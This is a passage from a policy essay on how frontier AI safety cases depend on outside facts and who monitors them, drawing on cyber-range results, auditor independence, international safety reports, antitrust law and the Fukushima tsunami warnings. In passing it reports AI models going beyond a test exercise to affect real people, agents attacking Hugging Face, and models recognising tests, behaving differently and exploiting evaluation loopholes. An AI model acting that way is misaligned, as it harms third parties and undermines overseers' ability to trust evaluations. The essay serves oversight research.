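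The reviewers had trouble even with the part of the environment that Google controls. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A model working inside Android has many more ways to cause harm than one that helps a research team. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a model of the environment the developer had in mind, including any unwritten assumptions. For an external premise, that would mean asking the developer what it assumed about rivals and attackers.

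The reviewers were also unhappy with how the case is meant to stay valid between tests. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the ability levels that worry it. If a model stays under a threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. But some of these abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make products more useful, so the company is working to increase them. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. That trigger would also help outsiders who see the behaviour first.

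Their list of events that should prompt a reassessment includes new threat intelligence, but such a list is only useful if somebody is following the news. The review couldn't do that, because it appeared about a year after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. The case was meant to cover successor models for only four months, so by its own terms it had probably lapsed by then. Spending four person-months on a review is reasonable for understanding how a developer argues, but much too slow for checking whether a premise is still true.

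### The UK institute's cyber ranges

Government institutes are better placed to do that. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. Because it tests models from several companies, the results are comparable in a way that those from developers' own tests often aren't.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in unaided in every run they completed, and both did original security research to get in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had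 released to the public in July, never succeeded.

Suppose a developer wrote in July that OpenAI's best public model could not break into a hardened company network by itself. The institute's results support that premise for GPT-5.6 Sol but contradict it for the models that followed. The premise could become false even if the developer's own model stayed the same. If the developer reviewed its premises every six months, it might not have checked this one again until January.

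It is harder to judge how much of the safety case fails with the premise. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Alert security staff at a company might have stopped the intrusion. The result therefore weakens a claim about what the models can do much more than a claim about what attackers can do with the products on sale.

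Money, however, is a weak barrier. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' example have less than $30,000, enough for up to 178 runs at that price, although they would first have to get past the safeguards.

The institute's own assumptions can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and has since changed the practice. The institute and Anthropic both published investigations in October, so in this case Anthropic was also checking the institute.

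### Who had to respond in December?

The institute told the public that a premise had failed, which most arrangements for monitoring premises don't do. But it can't require anyone to revise a safety case. OpenAI had the most direct reason to act because the models were its own. However, it had already rated both "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said the result supported that rating.

The position of other developers depends on what they had promised and where they operate:

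| Who | What the December result obliged them to do |
|---|---|
| A signatory of the Code whose Model Report relied on the premise | Update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" if the result materially undermined its justification |
| A developer under the California law | Nothing new, unless its own framework made such a result a trigger |
| Anthropic, under its voluntary policy | Nothing before the next scheduled Risk Report |
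| A bank or hospital that relied on a developer's claim | Nothing under these rules, and no developer had to warn it |

Another gap is that none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers users who attack computer networks. The thresholds concern two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned models, and automated research. Even a more sensitive trigger might therefore not have connected the institute's result to a claim in a Risk Report. Anthropic can still respond, and it has commercial and safety reasons to follow what OpenAI's models can do.

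The Code is the strongest of these rules, and the institute's report makes it stronger, because a signatory can no longer easily claim not to know what GPT-6 Astra can do to a hardened network. The AI Office would still have to show that the signatory had seen the report. An institute could provide that evidence by sending each result to the developers it works with and asking them to confirm receipt.

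### How independent are the outsiders?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't seriously check Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

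Anthropic's rules address part of this concern. They exclude reviewers who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with its staff, but not friends or people who share an office building. METR's record is better evidence that a reviewer can do more than please its host. In May 2026 METR published a finding that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support, and in November it wrote that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

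The point about authority is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It also cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These are promises, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement if it became inconvenient. Doing so would bring bad publicity, but perhaps that would hurt the company less than delaying a product.

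METR can probably afford to stop working with any one company, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it couldn't easily replace the access it would lose. Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose "revenue, reputation and success" depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR's revenue is reasonably safe, but much of its reputation comes from seeing things that other outsiders can't.

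In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that reviewers should also publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then tell a tough reviewer from a friendly one. Competitors would benefit too, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details privately. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" safety claims is the right aim yet, since most are too vague to prove or disprove. By Cotra's standard of transparency, the institute's cyber range results are more useful to other developers than the redacted assessment of Anthropic, even though METR had far deeper access.

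Government institutes don't need AI companies' money or approval in the same way, but they have mostly relied on voluntary agreements to test models before release. Governments can also change the institutes' purpose. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

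Neither change did much harm to the monitoring of external premises, because both bodies kept working on cyberattacks and weapons. Still, a developer that relies on an institute's tests can't be sure the institute will run them again next year, which is a reason to have more than one body able to test the same premise.

### What happened to pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewers chosen by the party they review comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

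*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator on 473 plants. Roughly half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams checked the auditors' readings by remeasuring emissions at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

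Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

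Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the problem was mainly the incentives, not a shortage of honest people. It also suggests that a ban on financial interests, such as the one Illinois will apply to its auditors, isn't enough, because an auditor in Gujarat could fear losing a plant's business without owning shares in it.

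The figures themselves don't apply to AI. METR has disagreed with Anthropic, whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported nearly every plant as just under the limit, and METR has more to lose from a reputation for leniency than a small auditing firm there did. Instruments can also measure smoke, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned. Once the regulator had honest readings, it could punish plants, but METR can't punish a developer. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

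Assigning reviewers at random would be difficult, since few organisations can review a frontier developer and a lottery among three or four would make little difference. A central fund is more practical. Developers could pay into it, and a regulator or a board such as Anthropic's Trust could choose the reviewers.

The repeat measurements may be the easiest part to copy, especially for external premises. If an institute reports that a freely available model can guide a novice through breaking into a company network, a second team can download the model and repeat the test without asking any developer for permission. No outside team could do the same with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

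## What can shared public assessments supply?

Anyone can repeat a test of a freely available model, but somebody has to pay for it. A developer that pays and publishes the result also helps competitors that paid nothing. Developers will therefore probably monitor shared premises less than they would like one another to. Governments and the UN now support assessments that everybody can read. Developers also exchange some information privately, though competition law makes them cautious about it.

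### Why nobody pays for a common watch

Suppose five developers each have a safety case that assumes no freely available model can guide a novice through breaking into a company network. Monitoring for such a model costs 3 units, and a reliable answer is worth 1 unit to each developer. A developer that paid the full cost itself would lose 2 units, so it has no reason to start. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 0.6 units and comes out 0.4 ahead.

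An agreement to split the bill is hard to sustain. A developer that leaves but can still read the results gains 1 instead of 0.4. The four that remain pay 0.75 each and gain 0.25. If another leaves, the remaining three pay 1 each and gain nothing, so they may as well stop.

The members could keep the results to themselves. That would remove the temptation to leave, but it would shut out banks, hospitals and other developers that could have used the results at no extra cost. Suppose these outsiders would gain 10 between them. The watch is then worth 15 and costs 3, but none of the outsiders' 10 goes to the five developers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about safety work in general: many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them.

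The example assumes that the developers are all alike. A market leader with 4 at stake would pay the whole 3 itself because it would still gain, and the others would benefit if it published what it found. But a company that pays alone also decides what to monitor and what to publish, and it has little reason to look for news that would delay its own products. This is a good argument for funding the monitoring with public money.

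### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known public assessment is the International AI Safety Report. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, asked for the report so they would have a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

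More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed. The writers had full discretion over the content and received technical feedback from an advisory panel. Its members represent 29 countries, including China, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States is not represented on the panel, although most of the leading developers are American. However, researchers at American universities helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it, so they should know what it contains.

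Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers probably benefit from having part of their secretariat in a body that tests frontier models. But this also makes the report depend on a government that has already changed the UK institute's name and priorities once.

The writers don't make specific policy recommendations. They can report that a kind of test has become less reliable, but they won't tell developers to rerun their tests or regulators to demand it. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence, but readers don't learn from the report who should act.

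In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, the team published a short interim report, the First Key Update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field. They reported that between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. During 2025, leading models' scores also rose from below 10 per cent to almost 30 per cent on a test of writing working exploits for real software flaws at the first attempt. A developer that had assumed in January that attackers would get little such help from AI had reason to recheck that assumption well before the next annual edition.

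A Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. In AAP's press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide" decision-makers with timely updates. But no further update seems to have appeared since the February 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), a web page revised in June 2026, still lists only two. This is surprising because in 2025 the team thought nine months was too long to wait, and AI development has not slowed since.

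### What the findings supply for each kind of premise

The February edition and the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) together cover all five kinds of external premise, but only in general terms. The developer has to work out how each finding applies to its own case.

| Premise about | What Bengio and colleagues found | What a developer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
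| Other available models | Downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap has shrunk | Whether any of them can do the specific thing the case assumes they can't |
| Attackers | Skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time | Whether attackers with the skill and money the case assumes can defeat this model's safeguards |
| Society's defences | It is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more | How quickly the relevant hospitals or power companies fix known flaws |
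| Test methods | Models more often distinguish tests from real use | How often this model recognises these tests |
| Competitors' safeguards | At least 12 companies have published safety frameworks, but there is little evidence of how well such practices work | Whether a particular rival's filters are stronger or weaker than the case assumes |

The finding about downloadable models is especially useful because developers can use the lag it describes to make forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. If downloadable models still trail by less than a year, one should be able to do the same by April 2027. A developer whose safety case assumes otherwise should plan for that assumption to fail by then. The lag is a better starting point than a guess, though it describes these models in general and could be longer or shorter for hacking.

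Even the stated uncertainty about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is useful. It means that a developer arguing that its model is safe to release because AI favors defenders can't present that claim as the settled view of experts. The claim may turn out to be true, but the developer would need its own evidence about the particular attacks and defenders its safety case covers.

### How a finding can weaken an old test

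The evidence on whether models behave the same way in tests as in real use changed between the two editions. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some models could recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, but that the practical implications were unclear. In February 2026, they wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

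A safety case can lose a lot of its evidence this way. Suppose a developer gives its model 1,000 simulated tasks in which it could sabotage a user's work, and the model never does. If the tasks are a fair sample of real use, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model would sabotage fewer than about three tasks in 1,000. (When something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

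Now suppose the model recognised 900 of those tasks as tests and might have behaved well for that reason. Only the other 100 are good evidence about real use. The same formula then gives an upper limit of about three tasks in 100, ten times the earlier limit. The developer's records of the 1,000 tasks haven't changed, but they now support a much weaker claim.

A developer can learn from the published finding that it may need this correction, but not that the number is 900, because that depends on the model and the tests. The developer might estimate the number by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Even a careful search could miss some cases, because a model may suspect a test without writing about it.

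A developer that finished its safety case in January 2025 and read each publication would have had a first warning after nine months and a stronger one four months later. Researchers had already published the underlying studies, so a developer that followed the field could have reacted sooner. The shared assessment mainly helps companies that have no specialists to follow the research. It also helps regulators, who can ask a company why it hasn't responded to a finding that over 100 experts helped to prepare.

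### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. It published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The findings cover seven areas, including economics, health, culture and human rights. The parts on AI science, security and the reliability of AI are the most relevant to safety cases.

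The panel warns above all that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This casts doubt on any safety case that assumes a developer's defences will improve as fast as the attacks on them. That assumption has less time to become wrong if the safety case covers one month instead of six.

Other statements are too general to test a premise. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. If so, readers should be wary of any safety case that claims near-certainty about the most capable models. But a developer can't use the statement to decide which of its premises has failed.

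The panel also plans thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", and these may be more useful for monitoring than its annual reports. For instance, the panel could publish a brief on what freely available models can do in cyberattacks whenever the evidence changed. The next annual report is meant to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027.

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, so readers shouldn't count their agreement as two fully independent opinions. The report also overlaps with the EU's Scientific Panel, whose chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and one of whose members, Adam Gleave, informally reviewed the February edition. It makes sense to include these people because they know the field well, but a premise that only they have examined still needs a check from someone else.

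### Findings that signatories of the Code must consider

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel can require a developer to do anything. But Measure 2.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to consider certain outside information when they list the systemic risks their models might pose. This covers relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, or other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office", whether signatories receive it directly or through a public release.

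The Code names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, as an example of such an initiative. It is unclear from the wording whether the Network is already endorsed or only could be, and whether the AI Office has endorsed anything else, since no public list of endorsed sources is easy to find. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report, signatories would have to consider its findings.

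Once a finding enters the process here, later measures require signatories to take it into account when they model each risk, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company therefore can't mention a finding in its list of risks and then ignore it in its conclusion.

The duty still has two weaknesses. A company can consider a finding and reject it, perhaps for good reasons. The duty also applies only during a full assessment, and a new publication triggers one only if the company notices that the finding undermines the justification in its Model Report.

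The AI Office could use Measure 2.1 well without endorsing anyone, because its own publications already count under it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the Office presented a review of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests. If the Office regularly published such reviews, signatories would have to consider whatever was relevant to their models.

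The Scientific Panel's publications count in the same way, although the Panel is still new. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. It meets too infrequently to follow every model release at its meetings, but it could publish short findings between them.

### What developers share with one another

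Developers have evidence that no public assessment contains, so it would help if they shared some of it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. This information covers attackers' methods and some of what other models can do, but not the strength of society's defences.

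The Forum deals with the free-rider problem by limiting the exchange to its members. A company that wants to hear about other members' jailbreaks has to join and share its own. This makes sense for details that would help attackers, but a developer outside the Forum gets no warning even if its safety case rests on the same premise. The Forum could help such developers by publishing short conclusions and sharing the methods only with members.

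The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 would have been a natural subject for the Forum. The companies could have warned the other members to stop relying on the affected kinds of encryption without explaining how to break them.

A company that receives a warning may also acquire legal duties. A specific warning from a competitor could give a signatory of the Code grounds that require it to update its Model Report. Some companies might therefore prefer vague warnings, or none. But a company that refused to hear warnings would look very bad if the danger later caused harm.

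The Code encourages cooperation. In its recitals, signatories recognise the value of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and of agreements to share information relevant to systemic risks. Measure 1.1 also lets them use "aggregate forecasts" made with other developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. The Signatory Taskforce discussed aggregate forecasts in March 2026.

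An aggregate forecast could show when an external premise is likely to fail without revealing any one company's plans. Suppose five developers each tell a neutral organisation when they expect to have a model that can break into a hardened network unaided. They answer February, April, June, July and November 2027, and the organisation publishes only the median, June. The company that answered November now knows that the median estimate is five months earlier than its own, so it should not write a safety case that assumes no such model will exist before autumn.

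The organisation would first have to settle some details. The middle date shows when the third of the five companies expects to succeed, but a premise that no model can do something becomes false as soon as one model can, so the earliest date, February, is more relevant. But the earliest date reveals more about a single company, and any one company could distort it with a false answer. The organisation could reduce both problems by publishing a range, such as "early 2027". The companies would also need to agree on what they were predicting, because each signatory defines its own risk tiers.

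Public forecasts avoid some of these difficulties. For the February edition, Bengio and colleagues used four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. A developer could use these to check whether its safety case depends on a single favorable scenario. But outside forecasters don't know what the companies have already built.

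### The antitrust problem

American competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information, but a court can treat an exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement, especially if it concerns prices, output or future products. Sharing a warning about a new jailbreak carries little legal risk, but a forecast based on each company's plans for its next model is riskier. This is another reason to let a neutral organisation collect the companies' answers and publish only a summary.

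The companies already face one lawsuit over what they have said about safety. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

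The suit concerns statements about slowing down, not exchanges of evidence about risk, and no court has accepted the allegation. But it could easily discourage companies from monitoring assumptions together. Suppose the Forum warns its members that an assumption many of them share is false, and three of them delay products in the same week. Each may have decided independently after reading the same evidence, which is how safety cases are supposed to work, but to a customer waiting for the products it could look like an agreement to delay.

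Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. These positions are compatible. Companies can already share a good deal, and a waiver might let them discuss legally riskier joint responses. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

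Guidance has worked before. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, explained that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could issue similar guidance for AI that lets companies freely share facts about jailbreaks, attackers and the reliability of tests, but not prices or launch dates.

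Political support is a poor substitute for legal guidance. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 11 days after the lawsuit. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord shows that the administration welcomes some cooperation on safety. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that companies gained no immunity merely because officials had known of their plan and tacitly approved it.

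Public assessments avoid most of the antitrust problem. When a government institute publishes a finding, companies don't have to tell one another anything, and each can decide for itself how to respond. Smaller developers and customers receive the same information at the same time. Publication is therefore the better choice when the finding wouldn't help attackers.

### Objections to relying on shared assessments

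The International AI Safety Report is cautiously worded partly because so many people have to agree on it, as critics often say of international reports, but more because the evidence often doesn't support anything firmer. Governments don't have the veto over it that they have over the UN climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line. Its wording is still too broad for many safety cases, since a developer needs to know whether a particular kind of attacker can do a particular thing. Asking the experts to judge a list of specific premises might solve that, but more consultation won't.

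The dependence on public evidence is a more serious limitation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons. Part of the published evidence also comes from the developers. For example, the finding that attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts rests on results that developers reported. A company that relied on this finding would be using its competitors' accounts of their own safeguards, which look more independent than they are when they appear in a shared assessment.

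Regulators could supply some of the missing evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the Code noted that the AI Office would receive "unique information" about how companies manage risk. They urged it to be much more active in international discussions, with due care for trade secrets and security. The AI Office might contribute summaries that combine several companies' reports, so that people writing public assessments could correct a mistaken general picture without learning any company's secrets.

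Delay matters most for findings about what models can't do. In the February edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose "loss of control" risks, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't meet that definition, but it shows why anyone using the February statement in a safety case should now check it first. Descriptions of trends, such as the lag of downloadable models, usually stay useful for longer, though they need checking too. The obvious remedy is to resume the interim updates, at least for the findings that change fastest.

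A shared assessment can also spread a mistake. If five developers each test a premise badly, they will probably make different errors, and one of them may notice a problem. If all five rely on the same publication and it is wrong, their safety cases could fail together. This risk is a reason to publish the evidence behind each finding, to let developers depart from a finding when they can show better evidence, and to keep some of the duplicate testing that looks wasteful in the free-rider example.

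The main weakness is that nobody has to connect a published finding to a particular safety case. Public assessors don't know what each company has assumed, and a company's safety staff may not read the assessment with their own premises in mind. Measure 2.1 helps when a signatory carries out its next full assessment, if the publication counts as a source under that measure. Outside Europe, the state laws generally let developers decide whether such a publication should trigger a review.

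A company could solve part of this problem internally. According to the abstract of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must give the people responsible for managing risk enough resources, including "access to information and knowledge". A company could meet part of this requirement by having one person compare each new public assessment with the conditions listed in its Model Reports. That person would need to know both the assessment and the safety case, and have enough authority to get the case reopened.

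Public assessments could make this comparison much easier by collecting from developers the external premises that their safety cases most often share, and giving a short verdict on each: it still holds, it is in doubt, or it is false. Developers could submit the premises anonymously, so that no company revealed the weak points of its own case. The International AI Safety Report could do this despite its rule against policy recommendations, because whether a freely available model can guide a novice through breaking into a company network is a question of fact.

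## How do nuclear power and medicines regulation divide this work?

The safety of nuclear plants and medicines also depends on outside facts. A plant's security plan depends on how capable attackers are, its flood defences on how high the sea can rise, and a medicine's safety advice on which side effects doctors have found. These facts can change while the plant or medicine stays the same. In all three arrangements in the table, public authorities do much of the monitoring, but companies have to act on what the authorities find.

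| Task | Attacks on nuclear sites, under international guidance | Natural hazards at US reactors | Side effects in medical journals, in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the premise | Authorities chosen by the state | The plant's licensing documents, which the regulator collects in one database | The company, in its product information |
| Watching it | Intelligence services, police and other authorities | The regulator's staff | A public agency for listed substances and journals; companies for the rest |
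| Judging whether it still holds | The authority that leads the assessment | The regulator's experts | Public agencies and a committee of regulators |
| Telling those who rely on it | The nuclear regulator | The regulator | The public agency |
| Revising and acting | The operator, up to a set level of threat; the state above it | The operator, under orders if necessary | The company |
| Checking that all this was done | The nuclear regulator | The regulator, which government auditors have examined in turn | Regulators, partly through inspections |

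### The design basis threat

A design basis threat describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. The best account of how governments should write one is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It includes a template with blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, tools and planning skills, whether they are willing to die, and whether an insider helps them. The guide isn't binding, but the agency says governments widely apply its security guidance.

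The state first chooses the responsible authorities. They collect information from intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces and public sources, discard what isn't credible, and describe potential adversaries and their abilities. The lead authority then keeps those who could cause unacceptable radiological harm. It should not drop an adversary because a site's existing defences would stop the attack, since an operator might later remove those defences. If it drops one for another reason, it should record that reason and reconsider the decision when new information casts doubt on the reason.

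The lead authority can then adjust the result for policy reasons. It usually assumes more capable attackers out of caution, partly so that defences still work as threats evolve, but it can assume less capable ones because of cost. The regulator gives the finished description to the operators. Each operator works out with the regulator how such attackers might strike its site, designs its security accordingly and submits a plan for the regulator to evaluate.

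For less dangerous sites, the regulator can instead keep the threat information to itself and tell operators which measures to install. This demands less of everyone, but an operator that doesn't know the reason for a measure can't easily tell when the measure is no longer enough.

Because a power company can't be expected to defeat an army, the state sets a level of threat above which it takes the main responsibility and the operator only assists. Frontier AI has no such agreed threshold. A developer can limit its safety case to novices with less than $30,000, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, even if no government has agreed to deal with the attackers it excludes.

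The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months. A review may come earlier if policy or the site changes, or if any event, at home or abroad, significantly changes the threat. The event needn't involve nuclear material. An operator can also propose a review. These triggers are much broader than Anthropic's, which concern its own models.

If attackers turn out to have an unexpected new ability, authorities should be able to warn operators without waiting for a full reassessment. Operators that hear of such a change informally should tell the regulator. The state can also define raised threat levels in advance, each with its own extra security measures, so that operators already know what to do when warned.

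The main advantage of this arrangement is that operators act on the threat assessment whether or not they agree with it. They can comment on costs and contribute what they know about local threats, but a company that would save money by planning for five attackers instead of ten can't choose the number. Cost can still influence the authority's decision. Design basis threats are sensitive information, so the public can't check whether a government lowered one because the danger had fallen or because guards are expensive.

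### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan divided the work on natural hazards differently. A government body assessed the earthquake hazard, but in practice the company that owned the plant decided whether to act on the assessment.

In July 2002 that body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of the seabed off north-eastern Japan. It judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, with a large tsunami, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20 per cent within 30 years. According to evidence that later came out in court, the nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) that August to calculate what such a tsunami would do, but dropped the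 request after TEPCO objected.

In 2008, during a wider review of earthquake safety that NISA had ordered, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It had designed the plant for 5.7 metres, and the four reactors that later suffered the worst damage stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. That July, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study which earthquakes the company should plan for. TEPCO did not build new defences in the meantime.

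In 2009 TEPCO gave NISA a lower estimate, based on a tsunami in the year 869, but even this estimate was well above the design height. NISA did not order any protection. It received the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site and cut off most of its electricity, and three reactors melted down.

A public body had therefore identified the danger and published it almost nine years before the accident. The failure came afterwards, because TEPCO, which would have to pay for new defences, also judged whether the finding was credible, and nobody gave it a deadline. Asking for more research was a reasonable response to a real scientific dispute, but the plant kept running on the old assumption in the meantime, so TEPCO had little reason to hurry its engineers.

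### How the inquiry and the courts disagreed

Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). In July 2012 it concluded that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed decisions" despite several opportunities to act (reported in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in International Business Times' *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*).

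The commission also found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". It thought that managers should prepare for a danger they can't rule out even before scientists have settled the details, and that TEPCO had used alternative studies to delay. The International House of Japan (2026) cites the commission's finding alongside a 2014 American report that blamed the accident partly on weak safety culture.

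The courts have been less sure. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, because it didn't think the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

In a separate shareholder lawsuit, the same district court ruled in July 2022 that the assessment was reliable enough to require action. It accepted that asking the engineers for a study was reasonable, but faulted executives for not protecting the plant in the meantime, for instance by making important rooms watertight. It ordered four executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that decision in June 2025.

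Lower courts also disagreed about whether the government was liable to residents. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that it wasn't. The majority reasoned that if NISA had ordered protection, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to match the 2008 estimate, but the actual tsunami was too large and came from too wide a front for that wall to stop. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that NISA could also have required watertight buildings.

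This disagreement arose partly because the commission asked whether the system should have prevented the accident, while the courts asked whether particular people had committed a crime or owed damages. But they also disagreed about whether the 2002 assessment was credible enough to act on. If someone other than TEPCO had been responsible for deciding that in 2002, Japan would have had an answer before the accident, even if it was the wrong one. The district court's 2022 distinction is also useful for AI. A developer may have good reason to question a finding that undermines its safety case, but this doesn't justify carrying on unchanged while it investigates.

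### The American response

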